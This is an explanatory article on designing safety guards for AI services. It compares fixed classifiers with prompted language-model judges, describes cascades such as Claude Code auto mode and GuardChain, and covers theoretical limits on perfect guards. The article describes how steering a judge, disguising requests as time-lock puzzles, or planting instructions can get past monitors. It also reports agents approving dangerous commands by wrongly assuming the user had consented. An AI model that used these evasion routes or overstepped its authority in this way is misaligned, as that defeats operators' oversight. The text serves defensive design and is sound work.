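Whether a classifier should block the question "How much digoxin would be dangerous for an adult?" depends on who is asking and what was said earlier in the conversation. The scores below are invented. Both classifiers have fixed policies and block anything that scores above 0.5.

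| Conversation | Right verdict | Score from the question alone | Score from the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse logged in to a hospital's staff system is checking a prescription | Allow | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A pharmacy customer fears that her father took his tablets twice | Allow, with urgent advice | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A customer has just written that her husband will not wake up tomorrow | Block, and alert a person | 0.4 | 0.9 |
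| A nurse reports that a patient has threatened to take an overdose | Allow | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A deterministic classifier that reads only the question has to give all four people the same verdict. A threshold of 0.5 lets the threatening customer through, and one of 0.3 refuses the nurse and the frightened daughter. Better training can't fix this, because the question doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

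A simple classifier can get the third case right without being promptable if it reads the whole conversation. The exchange classifier also gained from context. But the simple classifier also reacts to the threat in the fourth case, where a patient made the threat and the nurse is trying to prevent harm. To get both cases right, a guard must work out who threatened whom and what the answer would be used for. A fixed classifier could learn this from enough examples, but such conversations vary widely, and an operator may have only a handful. With so few examples, a language model with a written policy is likely to do better.

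If the policy allows nurses to ask about dangerous doses, the user's job matters, but the sentence "I am a nurse" is almost worthless as evidence because anyone can type it. The hospital's login is much better evidence, and the service receives it separately from the text under review. An operator could therefore let text make the guard stricter but let only verified facts make it more lenient. A program would read the login and choose the policy or threshold, so even a fixed classifier could treat staff and customers differently. However, someone could exploit this rule by planting a threat on a web page to make the assistant refuse harmless questions about the page.

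### Separate requirements for separate jobs

Checks on every message must be quick, but judging what a conversation means can sometimes wait until after the customer gets an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each of its answers, to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude returns a type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted judge flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another judge, so they don't account for what both missed. Because the system finds cases for people to review, it can tolerate delays and occasional odd verdicts that would be unacceptable in a guard that blocks messages.

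An operator can therefore set different requirements for a screening component, which checks every message, and a semantic system, which judges meaning in context.

| Requirement | Screening component | Semantic system |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed variation | None for the same text, version and settings | Some, if the operator has measured it and a person can review important verdicts |
| Source of policy | Rules or training data, settled before deployment | A written policy that only the operator can edit |
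| Use of context | The message, or a set amount of the conversation | The whole conversation, relevant documents and verified facts about the user |
| Speed | Tens of milliseconds on every message | Seconds on selected messages, or longer after the answer |
| Form of output | A score or a label from a closed list | A label, the rule that applies and a short explanation for reviewers |
| How to test it | Measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, repeat identical inputs, and reword texts without changing their meaning | Compare verdicts with human labels on full conversations, change the policy while keeping the text, and add irrelevant instructions while keeping the policy |

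## How can a fixed classifier and a language model judge be combined?

A service that runs both a fixed classifier and a language model judge needs a rule for cases where they disagree about a request. That rule largely determines whether someone who can steer the judge can also steer the whole system.

Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate runs alongside a judge with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If either guard may block, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, and a harmless one gets through only when both allow it:

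recall = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%

false-positive rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%

Alternatively, the judge could read only what the classifier has flagged, with the power to clear it. The system then blocks a request only when both guards object:

recall = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

false-positive rate = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

The table applies both rules to the imagined service with a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. In the last column, attackers add text that makes the judge answer "safe" every time but leaves the classifier's score unchanged.

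| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Requests the judge reads | Harmful requests blocked if attackers steer the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 0 | 900 |
| Either may block | 990 | 29,770 | 989,110 | 900 |
| Judge may clear | 810 | 200 | 10,890 | 0 |

Letting either the classifier or the judge block a request is safer than letting the judge clear requests the classifier has flagged, because an attacker who steers the judge still has to get past the classifier. If the judge can clear flagged requests, steering it disables the screening. Compared with the classifier alone, the safer rule stops 90 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 19,780 more harmless ones, or about 220 for each extra harmful request stopped. It also requires the judge to read almost all the traffic.

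The figures depend on independent errors. If both guards missed the same harmful requests, recall would be 90% under either rule.

### Rules that can only block

A program can be set to override the judge's verdict only with a stricter one. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a maker of workflow software, does this for content moderation. Claude first labels user-submitted text "safe", "review" or "block" and gives a reason. A short program then searches the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords. Any match changes the verdict to "block", and no rule can change a "block" to a milder verdict.

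In the recipe's example, someone praises a product and invites readers to email him for a special deal. The model labels the text "safe" because it seems promotional but harmless. The program blocks it because it contains an email address. The final record marks the override and keeps the model's verdict and reasoning next to the rule's, so an auditor can count how often the two conflict.

Running the rules after the model has two drawbacks. When the model answers "block", the program returns that verdict without running the rules, so an operator can't tell from the log how often they would have matched. The rules also don't run if the call to the model fails. An operator can avoid both problems by running the rules on every text, independently of the model. The rules still protect only against what their patterns match, and a steered judge could pass everything else.

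### A judge that may clear

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the other arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage filter that decides whether the agent may run a command without asking the user. In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers with a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the command, the same model rereads the same material, reasons in writing and may clear the command.

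| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, though with only 52 cases this is about six actions. Both stages are prompted language models, so the figures are evidence about the rule for combining stages, not about fixed classifiers.

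In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A stage that can release blocked actions is a target for persuasion, so Anthropic limits what that stage reads. A program removes the agent's own messages and everything its tools returned, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent then can't argue for its command, and an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The classifier also did better on the real dangerous actions without this material, but it can't check where the agent got a detail such as a job number.

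Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduces "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If hard denies are enforced only by the classifier's instructions, they are weaker than Temporal's override, which runs in ordinary code.

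### Limiting what the judge decides

An operator can also have the judge decide only the doubtful cases. Suppose the classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.9 and sends scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to the judge. Of the 900 harmful requests above 0.5, say 600 score above 0.9, as do 990 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The judge then blocks 270 of the remaining 300 harmful requests and 180 of the remaining 9,000 harmless ones. Together, the classifier and judge block 870 harmful requests and 1,170 harmless ones. Even if attackers could steer the judge, the classifier would still block 600 harmful requests.

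*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this design at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation classifier decided the cases it scored very high or very low, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the rest. One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The measure penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The best results came from sending Flash about 8% of the prompts. Most of the error bars overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The findings informed the activation classifiers that Google now runs in Gemini.

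The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues adds the two guards' scores together. For each exchange that the probe escalates, it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. A logit can be any number, so an extreme score from one guard can outweigh the other's score. With a blocking threshold of 0, an input with a probe score of 3 (a 95% probability of harm) would not be blocked if its classifier score were below about −3.7 (2.5%). An operator who worries about steering could set a minimum for the classifier score. With a minimum of −3, any probe score above about 2.5 would lead to a block.

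Adding two guards' scores helps most when the guards make different mistakes. On a collection of attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language model classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, but the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks on which they compared the combinations.

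The saving from a cascade depends on the price of its first stage, because every request pays it:

cost per request = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In the researchers' earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so escalating less would have saved little. The final system's probe uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of traffic reduced the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. The researchers measured the 5.5% over a month of shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

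### A pipeline of rules, word counts and a small neural model

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a cascade with a much simpler classifier in the middle. A rule list first searches the text for known attack phrases and fragments of computer commands. A classifier made of many decision trees then scores the text based on the frequencies of words and short character strings. It blocks text that scores above 0.65, allows text that scores below 0.35 and sends anything in between to Mamba-130M, a neural model with 129 million parameters.

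The researchers gathered 43,523 prompts from nine public collections and tested the guards in three ways. For familiar prompts, they split the whole set at random into training and test data. For unseen sources, they trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five. For obfuscated prompts, they altered the characters and spelling of the familiar prompts. The table gives F1 scores, with estimated costs for the single guards.

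| Guard | Familiar | Unseen sources | Obfuscated | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | $13.54 |
| Rules and word-frequency classifier | 0.909 | 0.435 | 0.942 | – |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 | – |

On familiar prompts, the word-frequency classifier nearly matched a fine-tuned language model at about a fifth of the cost. The full pipeline sent only 1.9% of those prompts to Mamba. The cost estimates multiply the time for a single request by the list price of a rented machine, and batching requests would make the neural models cheaper. The word-frequency classifier is cheap because it doesn't need a graphics processor, but it takes 49 milliseconds, compared with 24 for Mamba. A simpler linear version took 3.4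 milliseconds, cost $0.17 per million requests and still scored 0.964.

Putting the rule list first lowered F1 on familiar prompts from 0.968 to 0.909. The rules determined the outcome for 18% of these prompts, and probably blocked many harmless ones that no later stage could release. This is the drawback of letting a guard block prompts without later review, and an operator should measure it for each rule.

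On unseen sources, all five word-frequency classifiers in the study scored below 0.43. The rules and the word-frequency classifier together missed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks, or 72%. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as confident errors that never reached Mamba, but their counts suggest that at least 397 did, because adding Mamba caught them. The other 1,910, or 60% of all attacks, got past the full pipeline. Adding Mamba therefore raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, although Mamba alone scored 0.981.

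F1 is a poor measure here because 97% of the test set is harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would score 0.985. Mamba alone wrongly blocked 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with seven for the full pipeline. The full pipeline's weakness is clearer from its recall, which was 40% against 97.5% for Mamba alone.

The study's results also contradict the assumption that errors are independent. On familiar prompts, Mamba and a linear word-frequency classifier each misjudged about 4% of the test set, and 23% of their errors overlapped. The researchers take this as a sign that the two fail on largely different prompts. But if the errors were independent, Mamba would have misjudged only about 4% of the prompts that the other classifier misjudged. The overlap is higher because some prompts are hard for both.

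### Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar text

GuardChain escalates a prompt when the classifier's score s is close to the middle:

|s − 0.5| < 0.15

This assumes that a classifier will return a middling score for unfamiliar text. But the four-word classifier described earlier gave a score of 0.12 to "Forget what you were told earlier", which contains none of its four words. GuardChain's rule would allow the text without escalating it. The classifier has no evidence about this text, but its score looks the same as one based on strong evidence that the text is harmless.

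More generally, escalation is worthwhile if

P(judge is right) − P(classifier is right) > cost of asking the judge

with the cost expressed in the same units as the gain in accuracy. A confidence rule uses only an estimate of the classifier's chance of being right. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), such a rule is optimal only if the classifier's confidence agrees with its advantage over the second model. It can fail when the second model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs, when the labels are noisy, or when the data have changed since training. Attackers bring about the last of these on purpose. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of confidence-based routing on changed data as largely unexplored.

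An appendix to the GuardChain study suggests that the word-frequency classifier's failures depend more on what is missing from its training data than on the type of attack. In that test, the classifier scored 0.991 on the five "unseen" sources and about 0.35 on obfuscated prompts, nearly the reverse of the main results. The likely reason is that this version had trained on examples from all nine collections but not on obfuscated text.

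Widening the band that triggers escalation helps, but it sends more prompts to Mamba. On obfuscated prompts, raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 increased the appendix version's F1 from 0.35 to 0.65 and the share of prompts sent to Mamba from 3.6% to 34%. The researchers also trained a small model to decide when to escalate. It worked well on familiar prompts, escalating 1.1% of them. On obfuscated prompts, it escalated only 0.4% and did worse than a fixed margin, because it too had been trained on familiar text.

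Activation classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. One that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks placed in very long inputs. Another design averaged its scores over short stretches of text and used the highest average, so that a long harmless passage couldn't dilute a harmful one. Trained on the same short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks. Improving the first stage helps even with its confident errors, which a second stage can't correct if it never receives them.

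### Other reasons to escalate

Random sampling can reveal attacks that the classifier confidently allows, because the sample doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. Suppose a service allows a million requests a day and sends a random 1% of them to a judge with 90% recall. If attackers find a wording that the classifier allows and send it 100 times a day, the chance that the judge flags at least one of these attacks within three days is about 93%. The sample stops almost none of the attacks, but it can reveal a new weakness in the classifier. Reviewers would have to find that flag among false alarms, since a judge with a 2% false-positive rate would also flag about 200 harmless requests a day.

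Novelty detection measures how far a text differs from the training data. A simple version calculates the share of words missing from the classifier's vocabulary, which is 100% for "Forget what you were told earlier". Majhi and colleagues propose a signal of this kind for obfuscated text but leave testing it to future work. Novelty detection would also escalate harmless messages that mention a newly approved medicine or use another language, and attackers could avoid it by writing in ordinary words or padding a strange request with familiar ones.

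A service whose model can take actions can escalate them according to the damage they could do. In Anthropic's auto mode, tools that can't change anything run without a classifier call. File edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. The pharmacy could let its assistant look up a leaflet freely but send every change to a prescription order for review. A program can sort actions this way by the tool and its target, so confident wording in a message doesn't affect whether an action is reviewed.

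How risky a command is can depend on facts that the command doesn't contain. Uploading code may be routine if the destination is a private team repository, but a leak if the repository is public. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more of this context. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

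When the stakes are highest, the final reviewer is often a person, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But its own experiment suggests that routine approval can be unreliable. In a coding exercise, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so combining the two would have blocked less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual. They also became less vigilant during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Human review is therefore likely to work better if the earlier stages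 pass on only a few cases.

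## What can no guard guarantee?

Every guard in the tests above made mistakes. Better training data or a stronger model can prevent some of them, but for certain policies no guard can be free of error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) identify those policies in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

Here, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is any program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a decision to block or allow the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a guard can block everything or allow everything.

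A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes and correctly classifies it as forbidden or allowed. Amer and colleagues prove that for a language model that can produce every finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If the policy is decidable, the operator can simply use the algorithm as the guard. To prove the converse, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden:

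1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
2. Give the guard the text and the prompt that produced it.
3. Read the verdict, which must be right because the guard is perfect.

These steps form an algorithm that decides the policy. So if no algorithm can decide a policy, no guard can enforce it perfectly.

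An engineer also cannot make a guard for an undecidable policy perfect by correcting its errors one by one. If a guard misjudged only 500 texts, adding a table with the right answers for those 500 would make it perfect. A table would work for any finite number of errors, but no guard can be perfect for an undecidable policy. Every guard for such a policy therefore misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

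### Banned phrases and running programs

It is decidable whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list. A simple program finds every match in one pass through the text. It can also use a little context, for example by banning one word unless another comes right after it.

Now suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes small programs for the staff, and the policy forbids any program that would delete prescription records when run. The assistant might write a program that carries out a long calculation and deletes the records only if the calculation ends. To judge this program, the guard must determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program that has deleted nothing after a year may still delete the records later.

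| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text finds every match |
| Programs that delete records within their first million steps | Yes | A guard can run a million steps in isolation and watch |
| Programs that ever delete records | No | The guard would have to know whether any calculation ends |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | Gödel proved that no program can list all the true ones |
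| Messages that lead an ideal reader to a harmful act | No | The ideal reader carries out any program exactly, so this is the deletion problem again |

The last row is not a result about people, who don't carry out instructions exactly or with unlimited time and memory.

Most rules for chat services are missing from the table because nobody has defined them precisely enough. The rule "Do not give dangerous medical advice" doesn't yet define a set of forbidden texts, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable. For such rules, the lack of a precise definition is a more immediate obstacle than Turing's result, as it was in the comparison with Anderson's reference monitor.

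### How far the theorem reaches

The paper is the first version of a preprint, and its authors acknowledge that several results are close to known ones, including Henry Rice's 1953 theorem about programs. The proof of the paper's central theorem is short enough to check by hand, so the lack of peer review matters less than it would for an experiment. It is harder to judge how much that theorem implies for a working service.

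The proof covers any program that always returns a verdict, including a language model that reasons for an hour, so it gives no reason to prefer a fixed classifier to a language model judge, or the reverse.

It also sets no minimum average error, because it counts texts without considering how often each one occurs. Suppose the pharmacy's staff check a list of answers that makes up more than 99% of the assistant's output, and the guard allows only the answers they approve. The guard then lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of all answers. This is practical for a service with prepared answers, but the list would be impossibly long for an assistant that writes each answer from scratch.

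Real services also limit the length of their answers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. With a limit, the model can produce only finitely many texts, and a table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect guard. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the table would need about 10^5000 entries. If the policy is undecidable, no single method can produce a perfect guard for every limit an operator might choose. An efficient perfect guard might still exist for a particular limit.

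For an undecidable policy, every randomised guard has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on some output. Otherwise an engineer could calculate the exact probability that the guard blocks each text, block whenever it exceeds one half, and get a perfect deterministic guard. The 50% applies to particular texts and is not an average. Randomised smoothing doesn't conflict with this, because it guarantees only that replacing a few tokens cannot lower a score too far.

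If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no auditing algorithm can read an arbitrary guard's code and always determine whether the guard blocks all of those texts. This is true even if the policy only bans a single phrase. An engineer can still prove that a particular phrase matcher works.

### When the guard has less time than the model

Even a perfect guard may take too long to run. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for some language models, every guard that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful requests from ordinary ones. The attacker conceals the request so that recovering it takes more computation than the guard can perform, but no more than the model can. A guard with as much time as the model could also recover the request.

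The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but others can open only through a long series of steps, however many computers they use. The best-known candidate requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a very large number. Cryptographers know of no general shortcut for someone without the sender's secret, but they haven't proved that none exists. The proof also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Finally, it assumes that the guard has no access to the main model's internals while screening, and that ordinary requests vary enough that the guard can't distinguish a disguised one from them.

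Ball and colleagues conclude that an external filter cannot succeed if it uses far less computation than the model it protects. They note that Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading models it might protect. The encoders described earlier are smaller still, and perform the same number of steps on every text of a given length, so they can't do extra computation on a suspicious one.

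It is less clear how much smaller than the model a guard must be for the result to apply. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), sets out the formal condition. If the puzzle takes t steps to open, the proof covers guards whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were one half, a trillion-step puzzle would correspond to guards limited to well under a million steps. A guard with a hundredth of the model's computation falls outside the formal result. It would probably fail too if the puzzle has no shortcut, but that is a stronger assumption.

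The proof also constructs the vulnerable model, which recognises the puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. The pharmacy's model may not do this. The 2025 version concedes that such behaviour may be contrived, but argues that an outside guard has to work for whatever model it protects, and that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Its example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost victims over $60 million in 2016. This argument is enough to rule out a guarantee that a small guard will protect any model, but it is little help in judging the risk to one particular service.

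In the researchers' small tests, encoding harmful requests helped them get past two older generative guards in nearly every case. The encoded requests looked nothing like ordinary messages, so an operator could stop many of them by blocking text that the guard can't read. Blocking unreadable text would not stop the disguised requests in the proof, because they look ordinary.

Two designs described earlier avoid part of the problem. An output guard reads the answer after the model has recovered the request, so it can inspect a harmful answer in plain language. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output guards, even those that use more computation than the model, but it concerns harm that is itself extremely hard to assess, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harm is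 easy to recognise in the answer. The assumption that the guard can't see inside the model doesn't hold for an activation classifier. Such a classifier might detect the request once the model has recovered it, provided it keeps reading while the model works, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Checking the action instead of the text

For programs and agents, Amer and colleagues recommend moving the check to run time, where a monitor like Anderson's inspects each action before the program carries it out. Comparing that action with a list of forbidden ones is decidable.

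In the pharmacy, a monitor would sit between the assistant's program and the prescription database. The program could run its long calculation for any length of time, and the monitor would intervene only to block a command to delete records. No guard could read the text of every such program and correctly predict whether it would send that command, but a short piece of ordinary code can detect the command without error when it is sent.

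This works only if the monitor sees every action, can stop each one and has a complete list of forbidden actions. A program could bypass it by using a second connection to the database, or by overwriting every record with blanks if the list mentioned only deletion. The pharmacy could prevent the overwriting by giving the assistant's programs read-only access, but they would then be unable to do some useful work.

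A monitor also doesn't help when the forbidden act is delivering a text. If the assistant emails a customer the wrong dose, sending the email is an ordinary action and only the wording is harmful. The monitor would have to judge that wording before the email is sent, which is the guard's original task. Waiting for a later action would work only if the monitor could observe and stop it, and no software can stop the customer from taking the tablets.

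David C advises limiting what a system can do rather than relying on keeping malicious text out. That advice therefore has a mathematical basis for actions that an operator can list and intercept. Amer and colleagues offer a proof but no measurements, so they don't show how often real harms come from such actions.

### Replacing "never" with a rate

"The assistant never recommends more than the licensed maximum dose" is a promise about meaning, since an answer can recommend a dose in countless ways. Amer and colleagues advise writing such promises as a tolerated error rate under a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary. The distribution describes what people normally send, and the operator specifies the adversary's knowledge, access and number of attempts.

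Here is how the pharmacy might rewrite its promise, with invented figures:

| Part of the guarantee | Wording |
|---|---|
| Policy | An answer breaks the rule if two pharmacists, applying version 3 of the written policy, agree that it recommends more than the licensed maximum dose |
| System | Guard version 4.1 with a threshold of 0.5, on English answers of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Ordinary use | Pharmacists found no violations in a random sample of 30,000 answers that customers received in September, so the rate is plausibly below 1 in 10,000 |
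| Adversary | Ten testers without a copy of the guard made 200 attempts each and obtained a forbidden answer on 100 of the 2,000 attempts, or 5% |
| Cost | The guard blocked 1% of permitted answers in the test |
| Expiry | The figures lapse after three months, or sooner if the model, guard or policy changes |
| Responsibility | The chief pharmacist reviews complaints and can switch off the assistant |

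The guarantee needs separate figures for ordinary use and for attack because a low average can hide a high success rate for attackers. For a system with attackers, Amer and colleagues give the bound

expected loss per request ≥ α × σ × λ

where α is the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that such a request gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least that each such output costs. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker as capable as the testers, a service with a million requests a day would deliver 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 forbidden answers a day. A random sample of 30,000 answers would contain 1.5 of these on average, and about 22% of such samples would contain none. The clean sample from September is therefore compatible with 50 successful attacks a day.

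The 5% holds only for the adversary described, so an operator who uses a public classifier should give the testers a copy of it.

The figure also goes out of date as attackers learn. According to NIST, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) proves that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against prompts that attackers adapt to it. This means that some prompt will succeed, but it doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Vassilev recommends constantly testing guardrails by attacking them, updating them for each newly discovered prompt, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly. An operator can do this with a fixed classifier by freezing and testing each version, then issuing a new guarantee with it.

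A guarantee should account for wrong blocks, because withholding an answer can also do harm. A guard that blocked every mention of an overdose would satisfy the rule about doses, but it would refuse urgent advice to the customer whose father may have taken his tablets twice. Amer and colleagues argue that an operator can't assume such refusals are safe, and that someone needs the information, time and authority to challenge them.

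The pharmacy can still promise that a rule will never be broken if a program can check that rule exactly. It could promise that no answer will contain any of 40 listed phrases, provided every answer passes through the phrase matcher. It could also promise that no program written by the assistant will delete a prescription record, provided the database accepts commands only through the monitor. It would need to state these conditions alongside the promises.
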